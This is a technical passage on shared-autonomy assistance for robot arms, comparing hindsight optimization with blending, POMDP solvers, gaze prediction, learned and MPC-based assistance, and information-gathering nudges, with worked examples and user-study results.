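The method also does little to protect users from their own mistakes. Trautman gives the example of a driver who looks up from a phone, panics and jerks the wheel of a car that was under control. A blending system with α at 0.75 would pass on a quarter of that movement. The hindsight system, which leaves the user able to overpower the assistance, carries out the whole movement and adds a correction that may be too small to cancel it.

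Trautman's criticism that some blending systems count the evidence twice is easier to answer. Those systems use the inputs to infer the goal, plan a route to it, and then average that route with the same inputs. The hindsight system also uses each input twice, but once as evidence for updating the belief and once as the motion the user asked for. The two effects still add up. From (4, 0) at even belief, one push to the left moves the gripper one unit and raises the belief in cup A to 0.88, which adds another 0.76 units of assistance in the same direction.

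A builder who uses the fast version near obstacles should therefore add a separate collision check on u + a. Checking the user's input and the assistance one at a time would miss the case Trautman described.

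## When hindsight optimization is good enough, and what to use when it is not

Hindsight optimization assigns no value to learning the user's goal. In the made-up two-cup example, suppose the user is equally likely to want either cup and the next input will reveal which one. The belief in cup A will then become 1 or 0, each with probability one half. The average of V_HS over those two outcomes is half the cost-to-go for A plus half the cost-to-go for B, the same as before the input. Because V_HS is linear in the belief, no observation lowers it on average.

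The true value is the minimum over many policies, which makes it concave in the belief. If b′ is the belief after a free observation at the same position, then

E[V*(b′)] ≤ V*(b)

and the gap between the two sides is the value of the information. Hindsight optimization always treats this gap as zero.

Javdani and colleagues accept that hindsight optimization does not plan to gather information, because they expect the user's constant inputs to supply it "automatically when it matters." The system doesn't need to know which of several goals the user has when the same action is best for all of them. When the best actions differ, the user's inputs should differ too, which shifts the system's belief toward the right goal. They also cite work in other domains where information arrives without the system seeking it. The approximation did about as well there as methods that plan to gather information.

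### Different motions and different inputs

*Gaze Complements Control Input for Goal Prediction During Assisted Teleoperation* (Aronson and Admoni, 2022) made this defense precise by separating what the robot should do from what the user's inputs reveal. At a given position, two goals require identical motion if the best robot action is the same for both, and different motion otherwise. They are distinguishable if the user's input generally depends on the goal, and indistinguishable otherwise.

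| | Distinguishable goals | Indistinguishable goals |
|---|---|---|
| Identical motion | The system can predict the goal but doesn't need to | The system can't predict the goal and doesn't need to |
| Different motion | The inputs reveal the goal when the system needs it | The system needs the goal but the inputs don't reveal it |

Only the bottom right case is a problem. Defending hindsight optimization amounts to claiming that this case is rare or that little is at stake when it occurs.

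### A bound on the regret

Aronson and Admoni prove a version of that claim. Their proof uses regret, the extra cost of an action compared with the best action for the user's real goal. They work with rewards, but in terms of costs, if the real goal is g₁ and its best action is a*, the regret of an action a is

R(a) = Q₁(a) − Q₁(a*)

R_min is the regret of the second-best action, R_max is the regret of the worst, and |A| is the number of actions. The proof makes four assumptions:

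- There are two candidate goals.
- The user and the system choose from the same finite set of actions.
- The user is noisily optimal, with p(u | g) proportional to exp(−Q_g(u)).
- The system updates its belief on the user's input and then takes the action with the lowest expected Q.

Once R_min is large enough, the expected regret of the assistance satisfies

E[R] ≤ R_max / (1 + exp(R_min) / (|A| − 1))

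The proof first shows that the system will take a* whenever the user does. After seeing a*, the system prefers it to another action a′ if

p(g₁ | a*) [Q₁(a′) − Q₁(a*)] ≥ p(g₂ | a*) [Q₂(a*) − Q₂(a′)]

The left side is at least p(g₁ | a*) R_min, which grows with the stakes. Higher stakes can also increase the difference in brackets on the right side, although Aronson and Admoni say that the right side doesn't grow. But the probability that a user who wants g₂ chooses a* falls exponentially as a* gets worse for g₂. With an even starting belief, the condition always holds once R_min exceeds |A|/e, or about 1.1 for three actions.

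From then on, the assistance has regret only when the user chooses something other than a*. Each of the other |A| − 1 actions has a weight of at most exp(−R_min) relative to a*, so the probability of such an input is at most

(|A| − 1) exp(−R_min) / (1 + (|A| − 1) exp(−R_min))

Multiplying this by R_max gives the bound. If R_max grows more slowly than exponentially as R_min increases, the bound goes to zero. Multiplying every cost by the same number meets that condition.

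In the two-cup example, suppose the user and the system can each move directly toward either cup or straight ahead. The user wants cup A, and the system's belief starts evenly split between the cups. The table shows the first step when every cost is multiplied by the same factor.

| Factor | R_min | R_max | Expected regret | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.24 | 0.82 | 0.24 | Not yet guaranteed |
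| 5 | 1.21 | 4.08 | 0.33 | 1.52 |
| 10 | 2.43 | 8.17 | 0.20 | 1.23 |
| 20 | 4.85 | 16.33 | 0.04 | 0.25 |

With the original costs, the system goes straight ahead whatever the user does, because one noisy push isn't enough evidence to pick a side. At a factor of 20, the user almost always pushes toward cup A, and the system follows.

The bound is less informative about a real arm than it seems. In this user model, making mistakes more serious has the same effect as raising the rationality parameter β, so the user becomes more accurate. But a user with a tremor doesn't get steadier because the cup is fragile. A continuous joystick also has inputs arbitrarily close to the best one, which makes R_min zero and the bound useless. The bound also covers only one step, and small regrets can add up over a task. The proposition is better read as an explanation of why the method tends to work than as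 a guarantee for a particular robot.

### When the joystick can't express the difference

The proof also assumes that the user can give the input a*. Under modal control they often can't. Suppose the joystick is in a mode that moves the gripper only forward and back. The best motion is diagonally left toward cup A and diagonally right toward cup B, but the user pushes straight ahead for either one. The regret of the first step is then 0.24 times the cost factor. At a factor of 20 it is 4.85, compared with 0.04 when the user could push diagonally.

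Someone who steers alone and moves one axis at a time has to cover 4 units forward and 3 units sideways, in any order. Finishing the forward part first keeps mode switches down, so the user is not making a mistake by doing that. Aronson and Admoni conclude that the interface's constraints, not the user's suboptimality, limit the assistance in such cases.

If the user pushes only ahead until the gripper reaches (4, 0), the whole task costs 4 + 3 = 7, although the hindsight estimate at the start was 5. The cost depends on where the system learns which cup to go to:

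| Position where the goal becomes clear | Total cost |
|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 5.00 |
| (1, 0) | 5.24 |
| (2, 0) | 5.61 |
| (3, 0) | 6.16 |
| (4, 0) | 7.00 |

Even so, if nothing can reveal the goal before (4, 0), going straight ahead is the best the system can do when it considers the goals equally likely. Going ahead is wrong when the system could have learned the goal sooner. Suppose it can switch the joystick to the sideways mode at the start for a cost of 0.5, and the user's first push would then reveal the goal. Switching brings the total cost to 5.5 instead of 7. Hindsight optimization still moves ahead, because it calculates a cost of only 5.24 for doing so. Gopinath and Argall have built a system that chooses the starting mode to make the user's inputs more informative.

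Modal control can also mislead the belief update. If cup A stood at (4, 1) instead, four pushes straight ahead would raise the belief in cup A from 0.5 to about 0.75 under the approximate user model, provided the gripper stayed on the center line. But a user in the forward mode would have made the same pushes for cup B. The designer can correct this by calculating each input's probability over only the inputs the current mode allows. This removes the false evidence but adds no real evidence about the goal.

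### Adding the user's gaze

People often look at an object before they reach for it, so a glance may reveal the goal when the joystick can't. Aronson and Admoni tested this with 12 people who controlled a robot arm from home. Each had a joystick, a screen-mounted eye tracker and live video of the arm, and used modal control to grasp one of two cups.

The arm started midway between the cups. Users generally began by moving it forward and pitching the gripper to face the cups, and these motions were the same for either cup. The sideways position and the roll depended on the goal, because the cup handles pointed in different directions. A system given the goal could therefore adjust those two dimensions while the user was still controlling the others.

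The system chose its assistance by hindsight optimization in all three conditions, which differed only in the evidence it used: the joystick, gaze, or both. The gaze predictor matched each fixation to a cup, a robot joint or the mode display, then passed the sequence to a hidden Markov model trained on recordings of a similar task. In the combined condition, the system multiplied the two predictions and rescaled the result. Each person did four trials per condition.

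The joystick prediction rose gradually during a trial. The gaze prediction usually stayed at 0.5 until the first detected fixation on a cup, then jumped to nearly 1. Gaze gave a prediction within the first 20 seconds in 21 of the 47 combined trials analyzed, later in 9, and not at all in 17. Aronson and Admoni chose the 20-second cutoff because the assistance common to both cups was generally complete by then.

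Trials with an early gaze prediction were significantly shorter than both late-gaze and joystick-only trials, and users steered for a smaller share of the time than in joystick-only trials. This comparison isn't randomized, because the trials were grouped by where people looked, and someone who looks at the cup early may also be better prepared. The robot's motion is stronger evidence for the explanation. With early gaze, the sideways assistance started sooner, while the forward assistance was about the same in every group, as expected if knowing the goal early matters when the goals require different motions but not when they require the same one.

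Across all trials, adding gaze to the joystick didn't improve time, input or user ratings. Gaze alone was significantly slower than either of the other conditions. In 33 of the 95 trials that used gaze, the user never visibly fixated on a cup.

Wrong predictions from gaze alone were worse than missing ones. If a user glanced at the wrong cup, the arm moved toward it. The user then watched that cup to avoid hitting it, which the system counted as more evidence that they wanted it. One participant described the condition as "like trying to hold onto a slimy eel." The joystick predictor avoids a similar loop by scoring only the user's inputs, but the user's gaze was a reaction to the robot. Aronson and Admoni suggest using gaze for an initial prediction and dropping it once the joystick inputs distinguish the goals.

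### Solving more of the POMDP

Better evidence changes the system's belief but not how it plans. A planner that values information has to consider how its actions affect what it will learn. *POMCoP*, by Macindoe, Kaelbling and Lozano-Perez, does this for computer-controlled partners in cooperative games. It plans during the game, looking for actions that reveal the human player's intentions or hedge against uncertainty about them.

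Such a search needs a model of how the user will respond to each situation and must follow many possible futures. With three robot actions and three user inputs per step, there are nine branches at each step and about 6,600 after four. Searching four steps ahead would be enough in the two-cup example, but a ten-second reach takes 500 steps. A designer would have to search over longer moves, such as half-second ones, and let a faster controller fill in the motion. AssistanceZero, a newer assistant for a building game, uses neural networks to guide its search.

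Point-based solvers do most of their computation in advance. *Intention-Aware Motion Planning* (Bandyopadhyay, Won and colleagues) used one called SARSOP to drive a robot golf cart among pedestrians whose destinations were unknown. SARSOP represents the value of a belief by a list of conditional plans, each with one cost per goal. It concentrates on beliefs the system can reach from the starting one.

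The two-cup example shows how such a list works. Suppose the user gives no sign of which side they want until the gripper reaches (4, 0). If the gripper never goes there, the system finds out only by arriving at a cup.

| Plan | Cost if the goal is A | Cost if the goal is B |
|---|---|---|
| Go to A, then to B if necessary | 5 | 11 |
| Go to B, then to A if necessary | 11 | 5 |
| Go to (4, 0), then follow the user | 7 | 7 |

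The system weights each row by its belief and chooses the plan with the lowest result. It goes to (4, 0) if the belief in cup A is between one third and two thirds, and otherwise heads directly for the more likely cup. Once the solver has made the list, choosing an action takes very little time.

Making the list is the hard part. Bandyopadhyay and colleagues needed a finite set of intentions, a motion model for each, and a map divided into one-meter squares. Their cart had three speeds and chose among three accelerations once a second. They report that the best solvers of the time could handle hundreds of thousands of states. A robot hand that moves in six dimensions, with only 20 positions in each, has 64 million states before the designer adds goals. A new arrangement of objects would also generally require a new solution.

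In the golf-cart tests, the planner that used the whole belief was safer and more efficient than both a reactive planner and one that maintained the same belief but acted only on the most likely destination. *POMCoP* also supports planning with the whole belief, as does *Intention-Aware Pedestrian Avoidance*, which reports that relying on a pedestrian's most likely behavior often fails. But hindsight optimization already avoids that mistake by averaging over goals, so the golf-cart comparison doesn't show how much a full solution would improve on it.

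### Learning the belief and the assistance together

In January 2026, *End-to-end Optimization of Belief and Policy Learning in Shared Autonomy Paradigms* presented BRACE, which learns how much to assist through reinforcement learning. One part of the system infers a belief over the goals from the user's inputs, using a noisily optimal user model. A neural network then takes the whole belief, the robot's state and features of the surroundings, such as the distance to obstacles, and outputs a weight γ between 0 and 1. The robot carries out

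(1 − γ) × user's input + γ × expert's action

where the expert is a separate policy that can do the task alone. During training, the performance of the assistance also adjusts the inference. If a certain mistake in the belief leads to costly assistance, training changes the belief to make that mistake less likely.

The belief therefore determines only the amount of assistance, while its direction comes from the expert. If the expert heads for one cup, no value of γ turns its action into the shared straight-ahead motion. The paper proves that the best γ falls as uncertainty rises, assuming that extra assistance helps more with the user's real goal than on average across the goals. That assumption fails when the assistance is equally useful for both cups, and there is then no reason to reduce the assistance.

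The formula in a second theorem compares the best γ under uncertainty with the best γ for each known goal, so it measures the loss from not knowing the goal. The theorem is supposed to give the advantage of using the whole belief over acting on the most likely goal, but the formula doesn't measure that.

Twelve people used a game controller to move a cursor to targets among obstacles. The study compared BRACE with a deep Q-learning method (DQN), with IDA, which lets an expert intervene when its action seems better than the user's, and with a condition in which users set γ themselves.

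| Condition | Success | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No assistance | 72.1% | 8.44 s |
| User sets γ | 86.8% | 4.50 s |
| DQN | 89.8% | 5.62 s |
| IDA | 92.5% | 5.07 s |
| BRACE | 98.3% | 3.30 s |

BRACE's γ averaged 0.28 at the start of a movement and rose to 0.74 as the goal became clearer. In a simulated arm task with obstacles, three possible bins and simulated users, BRACE succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 74% for DQN and 68% for IDA.

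Training the two parts together seems to have improved the results. With a pretrained belief module that stayed fixed, success was 81.5% and the average time was 4.13 seconds. Joint training after the same kind of pretraining reached 94.9% and 3.08 seconds, while joint training from scratch reached 90.7%. Another test replaced the belief with equal probabilities for every goal, which raised the average time from 3.12 to 3.96 seconds. This shows that the belief is useful, but the paper did not test whether the whole belief is more useful than the most likely goal alone.

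BRACE requires much more preparation than hindsight optimization. Its designers calibrated the inference on 1,968 labeled cursor movements, trained an expert, built simulated users and wrote a reward function, then trained the system through five levels of difficulty. BRACE works fairly well with a mediocre expert. With an expert that succeeded only 63.1% of the time on its own, BRACE succeeded 90.5% of the time. Some of those tests used hindsight optimization as the expert, but none compared BRACE with hindsight optimization as a competing method.

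### Scaling autonomy by the entropy of the belief

Model predictive control plans a short stretch of motion, carries out the beginning and then plans again. *Intent-Informed Model Predictive Control for Shared Autonomy in Remote Manipulation Tasks* (October 2026) uses it to combine the user's command with assistance. Let p be the position of the robot's hand, p_h the position the user has commanded, and H the entropy of the belief, scaled so that an even belief gives 1 and certainty gives 0. Leaving out a term for rotation and a constant scale, the cost at each planned step is

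H |p − p_h|² + (1 − H) Σ_g b(g) |p − g|²

The controller minimizes this over ten steps while respecting speed limits, a minimum height and a minimum distance from obstacles. These constraints apply to the motion the robot will actually make, so they address Trautman's objection to blending.

Without the constraints, the position with the lowest cost is a blend:

p = H p_h + (1 − H) ḡ

where ḡ is again the average position of the goals, weighted by the belief. In the two-cup example, the assistance has no weight while the belief is even. A belief of 0.77 in cup A gives H = 0.78, so the assistance has a weight of 0.22 and aims at the empty spot between the cups.

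The method needs the goals' positions, a simple model of the hand's motion and a fast enough solver, but no training on demonstrations. It infers the goal from gaze and the direction of motion. Twenty people used it to pick three items in a set order from a container with six possible goals. The baselines were A-MPC, which weights all the targets by distance, and B-MPC, which is given the target in advance but leaves the user in control until the hand is near it.

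| Measure, per item | Entropy method | B-MPC | A-MPC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval time | 4.40 s | 11.22 s | 24.70 s |
| Path length | 0.47 m | 0.84 m | 2.37 m |
| Total joystick input | 19.70 | 49.76 | 108.12 |

All of these differences were significant. The entropy method beat B-MPC even though B-MPC was already given the target, presumably because it started helping much earlier. It reached 90% confidence in a target after 2.60 seconds on average. Users still rated the two about equally for control, predictability and workload.

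The results are hard to reconcile with Aronson and Admoni's finding that gaze gave no overall benefit. But the tasks were different, and the 2026 study didn't test the inference without gaze, so it can't show how much gaze contributed. It didn't include hindsight optimization either. An obvious next experiment would keep the constraints and replace the entropy-weighted cost with the expected cost-to-go.

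### Choosing a method

A builder can estimate what hindsight optimization would lose before building anything more complicated. They record people doing the task without assistance on the real interface, label each recording with its goal, and run the belief update on the recorded inputs. At each step, they calculate the regret of the action hindsight optimization would choose. In the two-cup example with forward pushes only, the regrets are 0.24, 0.36, 0.56 and 0.84, which add up to the 2 units lost. For a real robot, the sum is only an estimate because assistance would change the path.

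1. If the total regret is small compared with the cost of the task, use hindsight optimization. A better planner would have little left to gain.
2. If the regret is large because the inputs don't distinguish the goals, look for another source of evidence and keep the planner. Gaze is worth trying alongside the joystick, but the user must always be able to override it.
3. If the robot could reveal the goal for less than the regret it would save, use a planner that values information. A point-based solver suits a fixed scene with at most a few hundred thousand states. Online search suits a changing scene in which decisions can be a second or so apart.
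4. If there is no usable cost-to-go but there is an expert policy, a simulator and enough recorded behavior, train the belief and the assistance together. Compare the result with acting on the most likely goal, to check that the whole belief is worth the training.
5. If obstacles are the main difficulty, use predictive control with constraints on the combined motion. Don't let high entropy switch off assistance that would help with every likely goal.

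## Having the robot act to reveal the goal

Solving the full POMDP would determine when the benefit of learning the user's goal outweighs the drawbacks, but exact solutions are rarely practical for a robot arm. A method that needs less computation is to estimate how much the user's next input will reveal about the goal and use that estimate to choose the robot's current action. Hindsight optimization omits this estimate because it assumes the goal will soon be known whatever the robot does.

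In the made-up two-cup example, suppose the joystick has a forward mode and a sideways mode, and the belief in cup A starts at 0.5. If the joystick starts in sideways mode, the user will probably push toward the cup they want, and a push to the left raises the belief in cup A to about 0.77. If it starts in forward mode with the gripper in the same place, the user pushes forward whichever cup they want, so the push doesn't reveal the goal and the belief stays at 0.5.

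### Choosing the joystick's mode

*Mode Switch Assistance To Maximize Human Intent Disambiguation* (Gopinath and Argall, 2017) introduced the term inverse legibility for the aim of such a system. A robot's motion is legible if someone watching can tell early where the robot is going. Inverse legibility swaps the roles, so that the robot can tell early from the user's commands where the user wants to go.

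In their 2020 paper, Gopinath and Argall score each dimension k in which the robot can move. The system simulates the user moving along that dimension and runs its goal predictor on the simulated input. It then calculates four numbers:

- Γ, the highest probability of any goal a short time later
- Λ, the sum of the differences between every pair of goal probabilities at that time
- Ω, the difference between the two highest probabilities
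- Υ, how much the goals' probabilities would diverge if the motion continued for longer

The score is

D_k = ½ Γ Λ Ω + ½ Υ

The system calculates the product of Γ, Λ and Ω for both directions along each dimension and adds the two results. It then adds these sums across the dimensions in each mode and selects the mode with the highest total. In the two-cup example, with the Bayes update as the predictor, a push to the left gives Γ = 0.77 and Λ = Ω = 0.53, so the product is 0.22. A push ahead gives Γ = 0.5 and Λ = Ω = 0, so the product is zero.

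The score counts both directions equally, even when the user is unlikely to move in one of them. A mode can therefore score well because of a motion that no user would make.

Eight people tested the method on Kinova's MICO arm. They reached for one of five objects, or poured the contents of a cup into one of two containers and then put the cup down in one of two places. They controlled the arm with a two-axis joystick, which had five modes, and a head array, which had seven. The head array has three switches in a headrest, one to change modes and two to move the robot. A blending system assisted in every trial. In some trials, users also had a button that switched to the most informative mode, and they had to press it at least once.

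This option significantly reduced total button presses with the head array. With the joystick, users made fewer mode switches, but the extra presses to request the informative mode offset the reduction. Task times did not differ significantly, and neither did the average blending weight, which was 0.27 with the button and 0.25 without it. Users completed 92.5% of trials with the button and 97.9% without it, but only 14 trials failed in total, so chance could explain the gap.

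Users strongly preferred having the button, but only four of the eight found it user-friendly. The system took 2 to 2.5 seconds to compute each mode, which may have frustrated users. Gopinath and Argall suggest computing the modes in advance and storing them in a table.

A more basic problem was that users often requested the informative mode and then left it without giving a command. Gopinath and Argall think users may not have understood how their commands would help the system. The mode helps only if users give commands while in it, so a builder who adds a button for it also has to explain what it is for.

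### Moving the robot to a more informative position

The robot's position also affects how much an input reveals about the goal. The table shows this for a sideways push in the two-cup example, when both cups are equally likely to be the one the user wants. Knowing for certain which cup it is would provide one bit of information.

| Position | Belief in cup A after a push to the left | Expected information from a sideways push |
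|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.77 | 0.21 bits |
| (2, 0) | 0.84 | 0.36 bits |
| (4, 0) | 0.88 | 0.47 bits |

The last column is the mutual information between the user's input and the goal:

I(u; g) = Σ_g b(g) Σᵤ p(u | x, g) log₂ [ p(u | x, g) / p(u | x) ]

where p(u | x) is the probability of the input averaged over the goals. Gopinath, Thompson and Argall, in *Information Theoretic Intent Disambiguation via Contextual Nudges for Assistive Shared Control*, use this measure to choose both a position and a mode. It weights each input by the probability that the user will give it, which corrects the weakness in the earlier score.

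Their user model also includes errors in operating the device. Suppose a device registered one in five sideways pushes as a push in the opposite direction. A push to the left from the start would then raise the belief in cup A only to 0.66, and the expected information would fall from 0.21 to 0.07 bits. A mode that is informative with a precise joystick may therefore be much less so with a sip-and-puff device.

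Written as a cost, their objective for a position x and a mode m is

J(x, m) = λ Σ_g b(g) |x − g| − I(u; g)

The first term favors positions close to the likely goals. Gopinath and colleagues added it to guide the search when every position is equally informative, but it also rewards progress toward those goals. In the two-cup example, where the cost-to-go is the distance, the sum in this term is the hindsight estimate V_HS(b), so the objective is hindsight optimization with a bonus for information.

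With λ = 1, the lowest J within one unit of the start is at (1, 0) in the sideways mode. The system would therefore move straight ahead, as hindsight optimization does, and also switch to the sideways mode. It needs no detour because moving straight ahead helps with both cups and also makes the next input more informative.

The user and the system take turns:

1. On the user's turn, the user steers with help from a blending system.
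2. If the user gives no command for about two seconds, the system takes its turn.
3. If the belief is spread too evenly over the goals, the system goes to the position and mode with the lowest J in a small area around the robot. Otherwise, it moves toward the most likely goal.
4. The turn returns to the user, who can't interrupt the system before then.

### Is it worth moving someone's robot to learn from them?

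Moving the robot to learn the user's goal may slow the user down or annoy them. For example, the user of a feeding arm may see only that the fork went somewhere they didn't send it. Javdani and colleagues consider such movements unnecessary because they expect the user's ordinary inputs to reveal the goal when it matters. Their concern that questions may frustrate users also applies to exploratory movements, which are much like questions.

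The user may also push back against a robot movement they didn't want. A user model that doesn't account for the assistance would treat that push as ordinary steering and might infer the wrong goal.

Choosing a mode avoids part of the objection because it doesn't move the robot. It does change what the same push on the joystick does, but the user can undo this by changing modes again. When the robot does move, the designer can limit detours by raising λ, which keeps the robot on a path that makes progress toward the likely goals. With λ near zero, the robot can seek information almost regardless of distance. Gopinath and colleagues also keep each move short so that it feels like a nudge rather than a takeover.

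They tested the nudges with nine people, who used a sip-and-puff device to steer a simulated robot toward one of three or four goals. The robot could move in two directions and rotate, but the user controlled only one of these motions at a time. In the comparison condition, the system used its turns to move a random distance toward the most likely goal.

Trials were significantly shorter with the informative nudges. Users also took fewer turns, switched modes less often and steered for a smaller share of the time. The nudges therefore saved more time than they took, at least in this simulation. Users reported about the same workload in both conditions. They rated the nudging system higher for working out their goal quickly, but the comparison system higher for helping them move toward it. Users may therefore feel less helped even when they finish sooner.

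Some of the reduction in mode switches may come from the system switching modes for the user, regardless of what the new mode revealed about the goal. The nudging system could change modes during its own turn, while the comparison system apparently never did, and the count included only users' switches. A comparison with a system that chose modes only to save switches would separate the two effects.

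### How much to pay for information

Brooks and Szafir (2019), in *Balanced Information Gathering and Goal-Oriented Actions in Shared Autonomy*, introduced active learning to the problem. Their system moves to states where it expects the user's input to be informative, and it balances these moves against progress toward the goal it has inferred. A generic objective of this kind, which is an illustration and not their formula, subtracts a bonus from the hindsight cost:

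Q_w(b, u, a) = Q_HS(b, u, a) − w I(u′; g)

Here u′ is the user's next input, and w is the amount the system will pay for one bit of information.

In the earlier two-cup example, suppose the joystick is in the forward mode and switching to the sideways mode has a cost of 0.5. Switching has a hindsight cost 0.26 units higher than moving ahead, but the next input should then provide 0.21 bits of information about the goal instead of none. The system switches if w is above about 1.2 and moves ahead if w is smaller.

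Setting w to 1.2 is reasonable in this layout, because the full bit saves 2 units when the system has it from the start instead of learning it at (4, 0). If the cups stood only 0.1 units to either side of the center line, knowing the goal from the start would save at most 0.1 units. A system with w fixed at 1.2 would still accept a delay of one unit to ask the user a question that revealed the goal.

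The problem is smaller when the evidence comes from the joystick. A noisily optimal user pushes left and right almost equally often when the cups are so close together, so the expected information is also small. A designer who adds speech or gaze as evidence would have to adjust w to match how much the system could save by knowing the goal.

Brooks and Szafir tested their balanced system with people who were doing more than one task at once, and compared it with unassisted control and with a conventional system that only moved toward the inferred goal. Multitasking is a good test of the case for information gathering because the user isn't giving constant inputs. Both forms of shared autonomy significantly improved task speed and how quickly the belief settled on the user's goal, compared with unassisted control. They report trade-offs between the two forms, so the study is better evidence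 for assistance in general than for information gathering in particular.

### States where the goals require different actions

A robot can also make the user's next action more informative by doing the work that all the goals have in common. In *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026), the robot plans toward "critical decision points", which are states where people with different goals would take different actions next.

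For each goal, the system has a bank of policies that describe reasonable ways to reach it. Averaging the policies gives the probability of each human action for that goal, written π̄_g. The disagreement at state s after a history H of actions is

M(s, H) = Σ_{i<j} D( π̄ᵢ(· | s, H), π̄ⱼ(· | s, H) )

The sum covers every pair of goals, and D measures how much two probability distributions differ. A state is a critical decision point if M exceeds a chosen threshold.

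One choice for D is total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. For the two cups, M is then zero in the forward mode. In the sideways mode, M is 0.53 at the start and 0.76 at (4, 0).

Unlike mutual information, M doesn't depend on the system's current belief. If earlier inputs had raised the belief in cup A to 0.99, a sideways push at the start would provide less than 0.01 bits of information, but M would still be 0.53. Ghose and colleagues consider this an advantage, because a score that depends on the belief can lead the system to explore states that won't reveal the real goal. The drawback is that M also counts disagreements between goals that the evidence has nearly ruled out.

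The planner looks a few actions ahead, takes one action and then plans again:

1. It builds a tree of possible robot actions and human responses, drawing the responses from the policy for the most likely goal.
2. It scores the state at the end of each branch.
3. The robot takes the first action on the branch with the lowest cost.
4. The system observes what the person does, updates its belief and starts again.

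The cost of a branch is

J = λ₁ C_task − λ₂ M

where C_task measures how poorly the branch serves the task. Ghose and colleagues print a plus sign before the second term. However, their planner selects the lowest J and is supposed to favor high disagreement, which requires a minus.

### Cooking with an unknown recipe

Ghose and colleagues tested the planner in a competitive game of hide-and-seek and in a cooking task, where a person and a robot took turns preparing one of 30 meals and only the person knew which. Salad and stew, for example, share several ingredients. If the robot fetches the remaining shared ingredients, the person's next step is to put the kale in a bowl or a pan, and that choice shows which dish they are making.

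The cooking version of the cost is

J = λ₁ G(F) + λ₂ dissimilarity( bel(H), bel(F) )

F is a planned sequence of future actions, and bel gives the probability of each meal given a sequence. G is a generality score that measures how often the policies for all the meals would produce F. The weights are λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10. To limit computation, the planner looks four actions ahead and considers only the five most likely actions at each step.

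Ghose and colleagues' description doesn't fully match the formula. They describe the dissimilarity term as favoring actions that change the belief, but minimizing it would favor actions that fit the current belief, so it needs a minus sign. G needs one too, because general actions should lower the cost.

The paper's tests support the second interpretation. The robot predicted the meal well with the generality term alone and poorly with the dissimilarity term alone, though it took fewer unnecessary steps with the dissimilarity term. The general actions therefore seem to be what got people to reveal the meal.

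The main comparison used simulated people, with three trials of each recipe. One baseline maximized information gain, with an added reward for acting toward the most likely meal. Another, Bayesian Delegation, infers the task each partner is working on and chooses actions to match, but does not try to make the person's next action more informative. A third used critical decision points but ignored the history of actions. A meal made without mistakes took 18.7 steps on average.

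| Method | Average number of extra steps |
|---|---|
| Critical decision points with history | 0.70 |
| Information gain | 7.02 |
| Critical decision points without history | 9.46 |
| Bayesian Delegation | 11.0 |

The full method usually made its first correct guess in the first third of the task and its last wrong guess around the middle. The information-gain planner often took specific actions too early, such as fetching an onion when the goal was a smoothie. Bayesian Delegation acted on weak early guesses, and its mistakes accumulated. In two demonstrations on a real robot, with a researcher as the partner, the full method took one extra step in one and three in the other, while the baselines took between seven and ten.

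The large gap in simulation partly reflects how the simulation was set up. The robot had to act on every turn, so a system that was unsure of the goal couldn't wait, and each wrong action added a step. The simulated people made no mistakes and never changed their minds. Bayesian Delegation also looked only two actions ahead, while the full method and the information-gain planner looked four ahead. The results are good evidence that a robot that has to act should do shared work first, but they don't show how real users would react.

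For a robot arm, hindsight optimization already does much to reveal the user's goal. In the two-cup example, it moves the gripper to (4, 0), where the user's next sideways push is most informative about the goal. It doesn't check whether the joystick is in the sideways mode, so combining it with mode selection would be a natural next step.

### Telling the user what the system has inferred

The system can also get clearer input by showing the user its uncertainty about the goal. *Communicating Inferred Goals with Passive Augmented Reality and Active Haptic Feedback* (Mullen, Mosier and colleagues, 2021) combines an augmented-reality headset with a wristband that squeezes and vibrates. The headset draws a path from the robot's hand to each likely goal. A path turns from gray to orange as its goal becomes more likely, and it disappears if the system rules the goal out.

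The wristband is for users who have looked away. The robot chooses its assistance by hindsight optimization, and the system prompts the user when the expected regret of that assistance passes a threshold. Written with costs, the regret is

C(x) = Σ_g b(g) [ Q_g(x, a) − Q_g(x, a_g) ]

where a is the hindsight action and a_g is the best action for goal g.

In the two-cup example with an even belief, a threshold of 0.5 would trigger the wristband at (2, 0). If the user's answer identified the goal there, the total cost would be 5.61 instead of 7. The rule addresses much of the concern about annoying the user, because the system doesn't interrupt while the same motion still helps with every likely goal.

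The system then asks for input along the direction that maximizes mutual information, assuming that the user will respond along that direction. It asks for a sideways input by vibrating the left and right of the wrist, and for an up or down input by vibrating the top and bottom. At (2, 0), asking for a sideways push would reveal an expected 0.36 bits, while asking for a forward or backward push would reveal nothing.

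Ten people used a joystick to guide a robot arm while playing a game on a screen that faced away from the arm. The robot had four or eight possible goals, such as different places on a shelf or different ways around an obstacle. Mullen and colleagues compared the headset alone, the wristband alone, both together, and a display on the game screen that showed the robot's belief about the goal and gave text alerts.

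People steered for significantly less time with the headset and wristband together than with any other option. The headset alone did not significantly reduce steering time compared with the screen or the wristband. The combination also had the highest teaching efficiency, which is the final belief in the correct goal divided by steering time. This partly repeats the first result, since less steering time raises efficiency by definition. Game scores were significantly higher in both conditions with the wristband, which suggests that people spent less time watching the robot.

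Participants preferred the combination, although several found the headset uncomfortable. Mullen and colleagues suggest that pairing the wristband with an ordinary screen might work about as well if users could see the screen while steering. Every condition gave some form of feedback, so the study can't show how much time these prompts save compared with a system that gives none.

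## How the method did against predict-then-blend in teleoperation studies

Javdani and his co-authors compared hindsight optimization with predict-then-blend in two studies of people steering a robot arm. In the first, participants grasped objects on a table. In the second, they lined up a fork with a bite of food. In both studies, participants finished faster and steered less with hindsight optimization, but they leaned toward blending for grasping and toward hindsight optimization for the fork task. In a third study, on gift wrapping, participants worked beside the robot instead of steering it.

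### Grasping one of three objects

Ten people took part in the grasping study, which Javdani and colleagues reported in 2015. All had experience in robotics, but none had used this system. A canteen, a block and a cup stood in front of the arm in random order. Participants moved the hand horizontally with the right joystick and vertically with the left, and pressed a button to close the hand. Each trial began from the same pose and ended when the hand closed.

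The study was within-subjects, so every participant used both methods. They first drove the arm without assistance, then practiced grasping each object with each method. In the recorded trials, they picked up each object once per method. Half did all the blending trials before the hindsight optimization trials, and the rest did the reverse. The experimenters called the methods "method1" and "method2" and didn't explain them. Participants could still tell them apart almost at once, because only hindsight optimization helped from the start pose.

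Both methods used the same goal predictor. The blending system calculated its confidence from distance alone, and the hindsight system used the 2015 cost function, which penalizes departures from the user's command.

| Measure | Result | p-value |
|---|---|---|
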